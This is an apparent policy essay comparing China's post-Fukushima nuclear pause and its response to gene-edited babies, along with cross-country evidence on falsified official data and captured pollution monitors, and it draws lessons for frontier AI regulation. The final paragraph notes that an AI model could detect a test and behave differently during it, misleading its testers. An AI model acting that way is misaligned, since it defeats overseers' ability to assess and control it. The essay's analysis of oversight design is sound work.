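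The rules spared reactors that the state had already approved. Construction began on two of the four suspended units, both CPR-1000s, within weeks of the announcement, according to World Nuclear News' *Three Chinese reactor projects underway*. Another 22 second-generation reactors already under construction needed only minor changes. This kept costs down, but it means China will run dozens of second-generation reactors for decades.

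The condition on reactor design has held. The State Council approved eight more reactors on 31 July 2026, all third-generation and all in coastal provinces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026). The restriction on inland plants has lasted past its original deadline, and China still has no commercial nuclear plant inland, although Focus Taiwan reported in 2015 that 31 inland sites had passed a preliminary review. An inland plant relies on a river for cooling water, and the Fukushima accident made officials worry that a plant could pollute its river or drain it during a drought.

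The pace later picked up. *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026) reports that China has approved 49 reactors since 2022, or roughly ten a year, the rate at which it was starting them before Fukushima. *Çin'den nükleer kapasitesini artırma kararı* (Ekonomim) reports that China had 60 reactors in commercial operation and 36 under construction in April 2026. The country missed its capacity targets for 2020 and 2025. The freeze probably contributed, but so did a second gap in approvals from 2016 to 2018, when the first imported third-generation reactors were behind schedule.

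Official attention faded too. Lam, Cheung and colleagues, in *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, counted words in 234 articles on nuclear power from three state-run English newspapers. "Safety" appeared 1.26 times per thousand words in the three years before the accident, 5.42 times in the three years after it, and 2.37 times in the three years after that. English papers are partly for foreign readers, so they are an imperfect guide to what officials thought. Still, it is plausible that a shock brings a burst of concern and that some of it lasts.

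### The Nuclear Safety Law and the regulator

China adopted its Nuclear Safety Law on 1 September 2017, and the law took effect in January 2018, almost seven years after Fukushima. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the law gave the National Nuclear Safety Administration more powers and set up systems for disclosing information about radiation. A broader Atomic Energy Law had been in the legislature's plans since the 1990s but took effect only on 15 January 2026. NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* lists its principal drafters as the industry ministry and the atomic energy authority, whose job is to develop the industry.

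The research office had also wanted the NNSA to become an independent body directly under the State Council, but it still belongs to the environment ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) pointed out that the ministry was much weaker than the planning agency in charge of nuclear development and had publicly backed further expansion right after Fukushima. China-US Focus added that the NNSA often lost qualified people to the companies it regulated because they paid far more.

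International reviewers have become more positive. In 2016 an IAEA team urged China to guarantee the regulator's independence in the new law. In 2025 another team, invited by the Chinese government, called the NNSA "capable and independent", though it noted a shortage of staff and asked for a full programme to oversee safety culture (IAEA 2025). By the research office's measure, 60 reactors need 1,800 to 2,400 regulatory staff, and the fleet is still growing.

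An incident at the Taishan nuclear plant shows why independence matters. In June 2021, CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that had helped build the plant, had written to the American government about a possible radiation threat and accused the NNSA of raising the permitted limits to keep a reactor running. The NNSA denied this. Two days after the report, the ministry acknowledged that about five of the reactor's 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, and the operator shut the reactor down at the end of July. The leak was small and the NNSA may have been right about the limits, but the Chinese public learned of the damage because Framatome had written to the American government.

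### Germany and Japan after the same accident

Germany moved even faster than China. On 15 March 2011 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months. Shutting down working reactors was a larger sacrifice than delaying approvals. Parliament voted in June to close all 17 German reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023. A state election on 27 March, which Merkel's party lost, had given her a reason to hurry. A court found in 2013 that the government had acted unlawfully by not hearing a plant's owner first, and in 2021, under pressure from the courts, the state agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion.

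The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's reactor closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from the pollution of the coal plants that replaced the lost power. On that evidence, China's decision to repair its reactors and keep building may have been wiser than Germany's stronger response.

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. The earthquake shut down eleven, including the three that then melted down, and the government had the Hamaoka plant closed in May 2011. The other working reactors went offline one by one for routine maintenance and did not restart, so by May 2012 none was running. Only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. Japan produced 94 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity that year, compared with China's 485, according to Power Magazine's *Chinese Government Approves Eight New Nuclear Units as Major Reactor Buildout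 Continues*. Before the accident, Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement at least as bad as China's. But a commission of the Japanese parliament questioned officials and company executives in public and blamed the accident on collusion between them, and in September 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent one. Japan had suffered the accident itself, but it completed this reform in eighteen months, and China has not carried out an equivalent in fifteen years.

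### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed that he was trying to create gene-edited babies, and he announced in an online video that twin girls had already been born. He said he had made them resistant to HIV. Three days later he defended the work at a scientific summit in Hong Kong and mentioned another pregnancy, which led to the birth of a third child in 2019.

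His team had used CRISPR, a technique in which a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell's imperfect repair often disables the gene. They targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people inherit a version with 32 DNA letters missing, which protects them against most strains of HIV. The edits did not give the twins that version. According to the data he presented, one girl had new, untested changes in both copies of the gene, and the other still had one normal copy and was probably not resistant.

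The editing put the girls at risk for little benefit. Their father had HIV but their mother did not, and clinics can already wash sperm to avoid passing on the virus. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and an error in an embryo can spread through the whole body and pass to later generations.

### A ban with a small fine

Since 2003, the Chinese health ministry's technical rules for fertility treatment had forbidden the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. Research guidelines from the same year forbade implanting embryos used in research, but set no penalties of their own. Under the main regulation on fertility treatment, a clinic that broke the technical rules faced a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (a few thousand dollars), but no rule was designed for scientists working outside a clinic.

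In April 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported the first editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. That December an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences publicly warned that it would be irresponsible to go further before scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had reached broad agreement.

Officials appear to have learned of the births from the press. He Jiankui had entered his trial in a public Chinese registry on 8 November 2018, after the girls were born, with an approval from a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee. The hospital said the signatures on the approval were probably forged, and the city's health authority said the hospital had never registered the committee. Some people outside China had known earlier. The Associated Press reported that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, learned of a pregnancy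 that April and objected by e-mail but didn't alert anyone. Authoritarian rule doesn't explain Mello's silence, since he had no reason to fear the Chinese government. Mello and others seem to have kept quiet out of professional courtesy and because it was unclear whom they should tell.

Other countries had acted before the first gene-edited babies were born. British law already made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In December 2015, eight months after the Guangzhou paper, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would implant edited embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since.

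### The investigation and the new laws

The first official reaction was confused. The website of People's Daily, the party's newspaper, published an article praising the births as a breakthrough, then deleted it. On the same day, 122 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment as "crazy" in an open letter. The National Health Commission ordered an investigation, and on 29 November the science ministry suspended the work.

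In January 2019 Guangdong province's investigators announced that He Jiankui had forged the ethics approval and had sent other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because clinics could not treat men with HIV. They also said he had raised the money himself, but the American outlet STAT then found documents listing the science ministry and a Shenzhen agency among his funders. The state never published a full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had paid for work they didn't understand.

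A Shenzhen court tried He Jiankui in private and on 30 December 2019 sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Editing embryos was not a crime, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence. A licensed doctor who had done the same thing might have avoided prison.

The legislature closed that gap. Article 1009 of the new Civil Code requires anyone doing medical or scientific work on human genes or embryos to follow the law, protect health and respect ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The Biosecurity Law divides biotechnology research into three levels of risk, requires approval or registration for the two higher levels, and lets officials ban offenders from research for life.

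| Step | Nuclear power | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | January 2011, two months before the shock | December 2015, three years before |
| Shock | 11 March 2011 | 25 November 2018 |
| Halt | 5 days after the shock | 4 days |
| Safety plan or prison sentence | 14 months (plan approved) | 13 months |
| Binding law in force | Nuclear Safety Law, 6 years and 10 months | Civil Code, 25 months; Criminal Law, 27 months; Biosecurity Law, almost 29 months |

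More than five years passed between the summit's warning and the criminal offence, and broader rules took even longer. In February 2019 the health commission drafted a regulation that would have required its approval for any clinical research using high-risk techniques such as gene editing. Under the final version, which came into force only in May 2026, researchers instead file such studies after an ethics review, and ordinary medical use needs state approval.

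The case also changed how China supervises science in general. China set up a national science ethics commission in 2019, and the party and government issued guidelines on research ethics in 2022. Since December 2023, rules have required an extra expert review for a short list of sensitive research. The list includes some AI, such as highly autonomous decision systems where people's safety is at stake and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines against any clinical use of edited embryos. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, warned in 2023 that the new rules still did too little about private ventures, a fair concern because He Jiankui had worked largely outside his university.

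### Rebrikov's proposal in Russia

In June 2019 the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov told Nature that he was considering implanting edited embryos. He first planned to alter CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had targeted, in embryos from mothers whose HIV did not respond to drugs. He then turned to couples in which both partners were deaf because of a faulty GJB2 gene and whose children would inherit the condition. Unlike He Jiankui, Rebrikov announced his plans in advance and said he would seek official permission.

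Russian law did not clearly settle whether edited embryos could be implanted. Bloomberg reported that experts had discussed the question at a closed meeting in Moscow, attended by Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist widely identified as President Putin's daughter. In October 2019 the health ministry said that it would be premature to create gene-edited babies and endorsed the World Health Organization's position that regulators should not allow it. Rebrikov is not known to have implanted an edited embryo.

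Russia stopped a dangerous experiment before it happened, which China had failed to do. But the ministry's task was easy because it knew the man's name and his plan, and the scandal in Shenzhen had already shown how the world would react. The ministry also did not create a specific crime, so a scientist who kept quiet, as He Jiankui had, would face much the same weak barrier as in China before 2018.

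### Whether frontier AI would meet the same conditions

China and Russia acted after a shock that nobody could deny, when they lost little by pausing and knew whom to stop. The shock came from abroad for China in 2011 and for Russia in 2019, so an AI accident in America could in principle lead Beijing to act. Beijing already had one chance to do so, after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. TC260 soon described similar behaviour in its framework, but the government is not known to have suspended any training at home. The intrusion killed nobody and produced no images of physical destruction. Waiting for a shock is also tolerable only if the government can still respond after the first accident, which may not be the case after a serious loss of control.

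A bigger obstacle to a similar pause in AI is how much China would lose. Nuclear power supplied only about 2% of China's electricity in 2013, and coal could make up for any delay. A CPR-1000 reactor took about 52 months to build, so the nineteen-month pause lasted roughly a third of one construction period. Gene-edited babies had no legal market. Leading AI models go out of date within months, so a pause of the same length would put a developer several generations behind foreign rivals that kept working. Beijing also wants AI in every part of the economy.

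The 2011 pause suggests a less disruptive way to pause AI development. China kept its existing reactors running and let builders finish the ones they had started. The equivalent for AI would be to keep current models in service, let companies complete training runs already under way, and approve no larger ones until regulators had tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies would still fall behind, but much less than in a complete stop.

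The party responsible for a nuclear plant or a frontier model is easier to find, at least at first, because three state companies run most of China's nuclear industry and only a few Chinese developers can train a frontier model. This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights. Officials can also miss work before then, as they did when He Jiankui's team worked in one city for more than two years before they noticed.

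Earlier warnings had little effect by themselves, but they influenced what happened after the shock. The research office's report of January 2011 had argued for third-generation reactors, and the State Council required them when it lifted the pause. In 2018 there was no draft offence covering gene-edited babies, so the court had to use a law against unlicensed doctors. For AI, drafts already exist in Zhang and colleagues' proposal and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines. Officials could turn them into a binding rule soon after an accident, provided somebody had already tested whether the thresholds work.

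## What comparisons across many states show

Democracies have generally lost fewer people to famines, natural disasters and COVID-19 than authoritarian states. But democracies tend to be richer and better administered, and researchers have trouble separating the effects of these advantages from those of elections and a free press. There is clearer evidence that official information in authoritarian states can be unreliable. When Chinese cities measured their own air pollution, they reported much less than automatic monitoring later showed, and local officials' promotions depended partly on the figures.

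### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued, most fully in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a fairly free press. He reasoned that newspapers alert the government to hunger early, and that voters and opposition parties give it a motive to send food. India's last great famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, and India has had none on that scale since independence. Sen put the death toll of China's famine of 1958 to 1961 at about 30 million. Local officials had reported imaginary harvests, and at the worst point, according to Sen, the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

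Sen tested his claim by searching history for a counterexample, so it depends on what counts as a famine and as a democracy. Olivier Rubin (2009), in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection*, proposed three counterexamples: the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. None of these killed millions, so they weaken the claim that democracies never have famines more than the general pattern that they rarely do. A bigger problem is that few countries poor enough to have a famine have also had a free press and stable elections. Most dictatorships also avoid famine most of the time, and China has had none since 1962.

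Sen qualified his argument in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), written with Jean Drèze, which calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Journalists and opposition parties can make a scandal of a famine, but find it much harder to do so with malnutrition that kills a similar number every year. A free press therefore seems to help most with dangers that are sudden and easy to see.

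### Natural disasters

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared annual disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had no fewer disasters than poor ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

These advantages usually come together, so it is hard to tell from only 73 countries which one saves lives. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, adds low inequality and low corruption to the traits researchers have linked to fewer deaths. Secrecy also affects the data. China treated death tolls from natural disasters as state secrets until 2005, after the period Kahn studied. If authoritarian governments hid deaths, their countries would look safer than they were, so the true advantage of democracies could be larger than Kahn measured.

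### COVID-19 and the missing deaths

Early comparisons of COVID-19 deaths seemed to favour authoritarian states. *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) tested whether false reporting could explain this. It compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, which are all deaths in a period minus the number expected from earlier years. For example, if a country normally has 40,000 deaths in January but has 52,000 in January 2021, it has 12,000 excess deaths. If its government reported only 5,000 COVID-19 deaths, the gap is 7,000.

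Some of that gap could arise without deliberate misreporting. A country with few tests will miss cases, and people may die of other illnesses because they stay away from crowded hospitals. Neumayer and Plümper therefore adjusted for infection and vaccination rates, the population's age, income, the strictness of restrictions and the quality of public administration. They measured democracy on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1 and administration with a World Bank index of government effectiveness. Their data run from March 2020 to December 2021, and the more reliable sample covers 93 countries.

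| Monthly deaths per 100,000 people | Moving from 0 to 1 on the democracy scale | One point more on government effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | 4.5 more | 3.8 fewer |
| Excess deaths | 10.7 fewer | 5.8 fewer |
| Gap between the two | 15.1 smaller | 2.0 smaller |

Official deaths are higher in democracies, but excess deaths are lower. The result for excess deaths only just passes a lenient statistical test, and it fails that test in a larger sample of 158 countries. The gap between excess and official deaths is larger in authoritarian countries, a much firmer result that holds in both samples. The difference in this gap between the most authoritarian and the most democratic countries is 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month, or about 6,350 a month in a country of 50 million.

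These averages do not prove that any particular government lied, although Neumayer and Plümper make an exception for Belarus, which never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021. In the larger sample, the World Health Organization estimated total deaths for countries that did not publish them, using a model that relies partly on the official COVID-19 count. A government that hid COVID-19 deaths therefore also lowered the estimate of its excess deaths.

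### State capacity and trust

Government effectiveness predicts excess deaths more reliably than democracy does. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, and a score two points higher is associated with 11.6 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people a month. That is slightly more than the difference between the bottom and top of the democracy scale. But the two measures overlap, because the index partly measures whether civil servants are independent of political pressure, which is more common in democracies.

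Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, used The Economist's estimates of excess deaths for up to 175 countries to examine how democracy and state capacity work together. Democracy on its own had no clear link to actual deaths, but among states with high capacity, democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies. Higher capacity was also associated with fewer deaths and more accurate reporting overall, and these links were stronger in democracies. One possible explanation is that a government needs skilled officials to control an epidemic and some public pressure to use them well. The main weakness is that the estimates contain errors, and Knutsen and Kolvani warn against relying on the figure for any single country.

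Weak administration can also produce false figures without any intent to deceive. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, divided countries' reported COVID-19 deaths by their excess deaths as a measure of accuracy. This ratio had a correlation of 0.69 with state capacity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A low official count from a poor dictatorship could therefore mean that the government hid deaths, could not count them, or both.

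Trust between citizens may matter more than democracy or state capacity. In a Lancet study that the Niskanen Center summarises, countries where more people said that "most people can be trusted" had much lower Covid case rates. Low corruption was the only measure of government, democracy included, that had a significant link to case rates. Excess deaths are a better measure than case counts, which depend heavily on testing. LSE's *When we talk about state capacity to deal with covid we shouldn't ignore interpersonal trust* (2022) found the same pattern in excess deaths, even among rich democracies, where regime type cannot explain much of the variation. Generous welfare systems might explain some of it, since the Nordic countries have both high trust and high welfare spending.

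China's low Covid-19 death toll in 2020 and 2021 is evidence of what a capable authoritarian state can do. But these studies all end before China abandoned its controls in December 2022, and including the deaths of that winter would make its record look worse.

### Death ceilings and promotions

Comparisons within one authoritarian state avoid many of these problems, because the regime stays the same while the incentives or the measurements change. In 2004 China's central government began setting yearly limits for each province on several kinds of accidental death. Officials could lose a promotion if their province exceeded a limit.

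Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared reported deaths with the ceilings. If provinces reported honestly, about as many would finish slightly above their ceilings as slightly below. Instead, far fewer reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 500 traffic deaths and 507 people die. An official could get under the ceiling by recording eight of them as heart attacks. He gains nothing more by hiding 100, so false reports bunch just below the limit.

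Bunching is good evidence of manipulation because officials cannot control accidents precisely enough to stop deaths at 499. It does not show how many deaths they hid in total, and Fisman and Wang had no independent count to compare with the official one. The ceilings may also have saved lives. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that tied promotions to safety, though officials had a reason to falsify those figures.

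### How automatic monitors corrected pollution figures

Air pollution was measured independently. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 Chinese cities. Beijing judged local officials partly on PM10, particles of dust and soot up to 10 micrometres across. Most of these cities automated their monitoring in 2013 or shortly before. Before automation, the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to Beijing, where nobody checked them.

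The old rules made it easy for an official to lower a day's average, because they required only twelve hours of readings. Suppose the air contained 60 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre for twelve hours and 140 for the other twelve. The true average would be 100, but a bureau could submit the cleaner half and report 60. The new rules required at least 20 hours, so leaving out the four worst would lower the average only to 92. Automation made even this difficult, because the stations sent their readings to Beijing in real time and software flagged any that were inconsistent with those from nearby stations.

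Greenstone and colleagues compared PM10 readings from just before and just after each city's stations switched to automatic reporting. Reported levels jumped by 35 micrograms, or 35% of the later average of 99.5. An earlier estimate implies that people who permanently breathed air worse by that amount would lose an average of 2.24 years of life.

The air itself did not get worse that day. Satellite readings showed no jump, and neither did the monitors at American diplomatic missions in five Chinese cities. The instruments for PM10 had not changed, so new equipment could not explain the jump. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the index used to judge officials, rose by only 6%. Little besides false or selective reporting could explain this pattern. Many cities switched on 1 January, when winter pollution is heavy, which is a weakness in the evidence, but the jump remained after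 Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for season and weather. The reported figures also stayed higher over the following year.

Not every city cheated, and the jump was statistically clear in 33 of the 74 cities with complete enough data. In 12 cities it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air under-reported more, so the figures were least reliable where people most needed them. Online searches for face masks tripled after the switch. Publicity about the new monitors may explain some of that increase, but people had evidently been buying less protection than they would have with accurate information.

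Outside pressure helped bring about this reform. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly pollution readings, which were usually higher than the official ones. Public doubts grew, and in 2012 the government revised its standards. It spent heavily on better information when it could have tried to discredit the embassy's monitor and left the system alone. This shows that an authoritarian leadership will sometimes pay to find out what its subordinates are hiding.

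### How cities won over their new monitors

Some local officials got around the automatic system by spraying water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government had six private firms take over running the stations from the cities. The environment ministry paid the firms itself and spread each firm's work across several provinces so that no firm would become too close to any one local government.

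Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, show how cities got around this too. They began buying other services from the firm that monitored them, such as equipment for additional stations. Among cities and firms that did business at some point, the chance of a contract in a given quarter started at 12.5% and rose by 16.6 percentage points more if the firm was the city's monitor. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger and so could still hope for promotion.

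After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, but pollution measured by satellite did not change significantly. Officials also became less likely to penalise polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station than those farther away. By a rough calculation, in cities that began with dirtier air, the contracts were associated with losing 65% to 130% of the average improvement from real-time monitoring.

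Cities chose whether to sign these contracts, so those that signed may have differed from the others in other ways. But the reported and satellite figures moved together before the first contract and diverged afterwards, which supports the view that the firms were returning a favour. The distortion was also much smaller than the 35% that automation had exposed. Moving the measurements out of local control seems to have worked fairly well, although the central government had to keep monitoring the people it had hired.

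False reporting also occurs outside authoritarian states. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported that a factory complied when it did not. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. India had competitive elections, but the auditors still had a reason to please their clients until the researchers changed who paid them.

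### What these data cannot settle

Norway is very democratic and has had few excess deaths during COVID, while Belarus is undemocratic and has had many, according to The Conversation's *Stronger democracies have seen fewer excess deaths during COVID*. But Norway is also much richer, and its people trust one another more. Statisticians try to separate the effects of such differences by comparing many countries at once, but the results depend on which countries and measures they choose. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, describes a study of 185 countries in which democracy was associated with less spread of the virus in rich countries and more in poor ones.

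A cross-country average is also a poor guide to China. In a sample of 158 countries, China counts no more than Belarus, and few other authoritarian states combine China's wealth with its administrative capacity. The studies of pollution and accidental deaths are more useful here because they deal with China directly, but they concern local officials and provide little evidence about what the top leaders would do with accurate information.

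No data set contains an AI catastrophe either. Governments have had many floods, epidemics and industrial accidents to learn from, but in a serious loss of control over AI, a country's first response might matter more than its average response.

### What the pollution results imply for AI tests

None of these studies examined AI developers, so applying the pollution results to AI is an inference. A company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position as a city bureau before monitoring was automated. The company takes the measurements, chooses which ones to submit and may have to delay a product if the number is too high. Some companies would therefore probably report less danger than an outsider would find, especially when their models are close to a limit. They could do this without inventing results, by giving the model fewer attempts at a difficult task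 or by ending the tests after a reassuring score.

Someone else should therefore run the same tests on the same model and send the raw results directly to the regulator. The regulator should choose and pay the testers, and bar them from selling other services to the developers they test. Chinese cities exploited the absence of such a rule after 2016.

China's internet regulator, the CAC, could look for manipulation in the chatbot filings it already has. It has enough of them to check whether the scores companies report bunch just above the 90% pass mark, as the accident figures bunched just below the ceilings. If they do, it could retest the models that scored just above the mark first.

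Independent testing would be less reliable for AI than for air pollution. Satellites could expose false pollution figures because measurement did not affect the amount of dust in the air, whereas an AI model that detects a test could behave differently during it, misleading outside testers as well as its developer.
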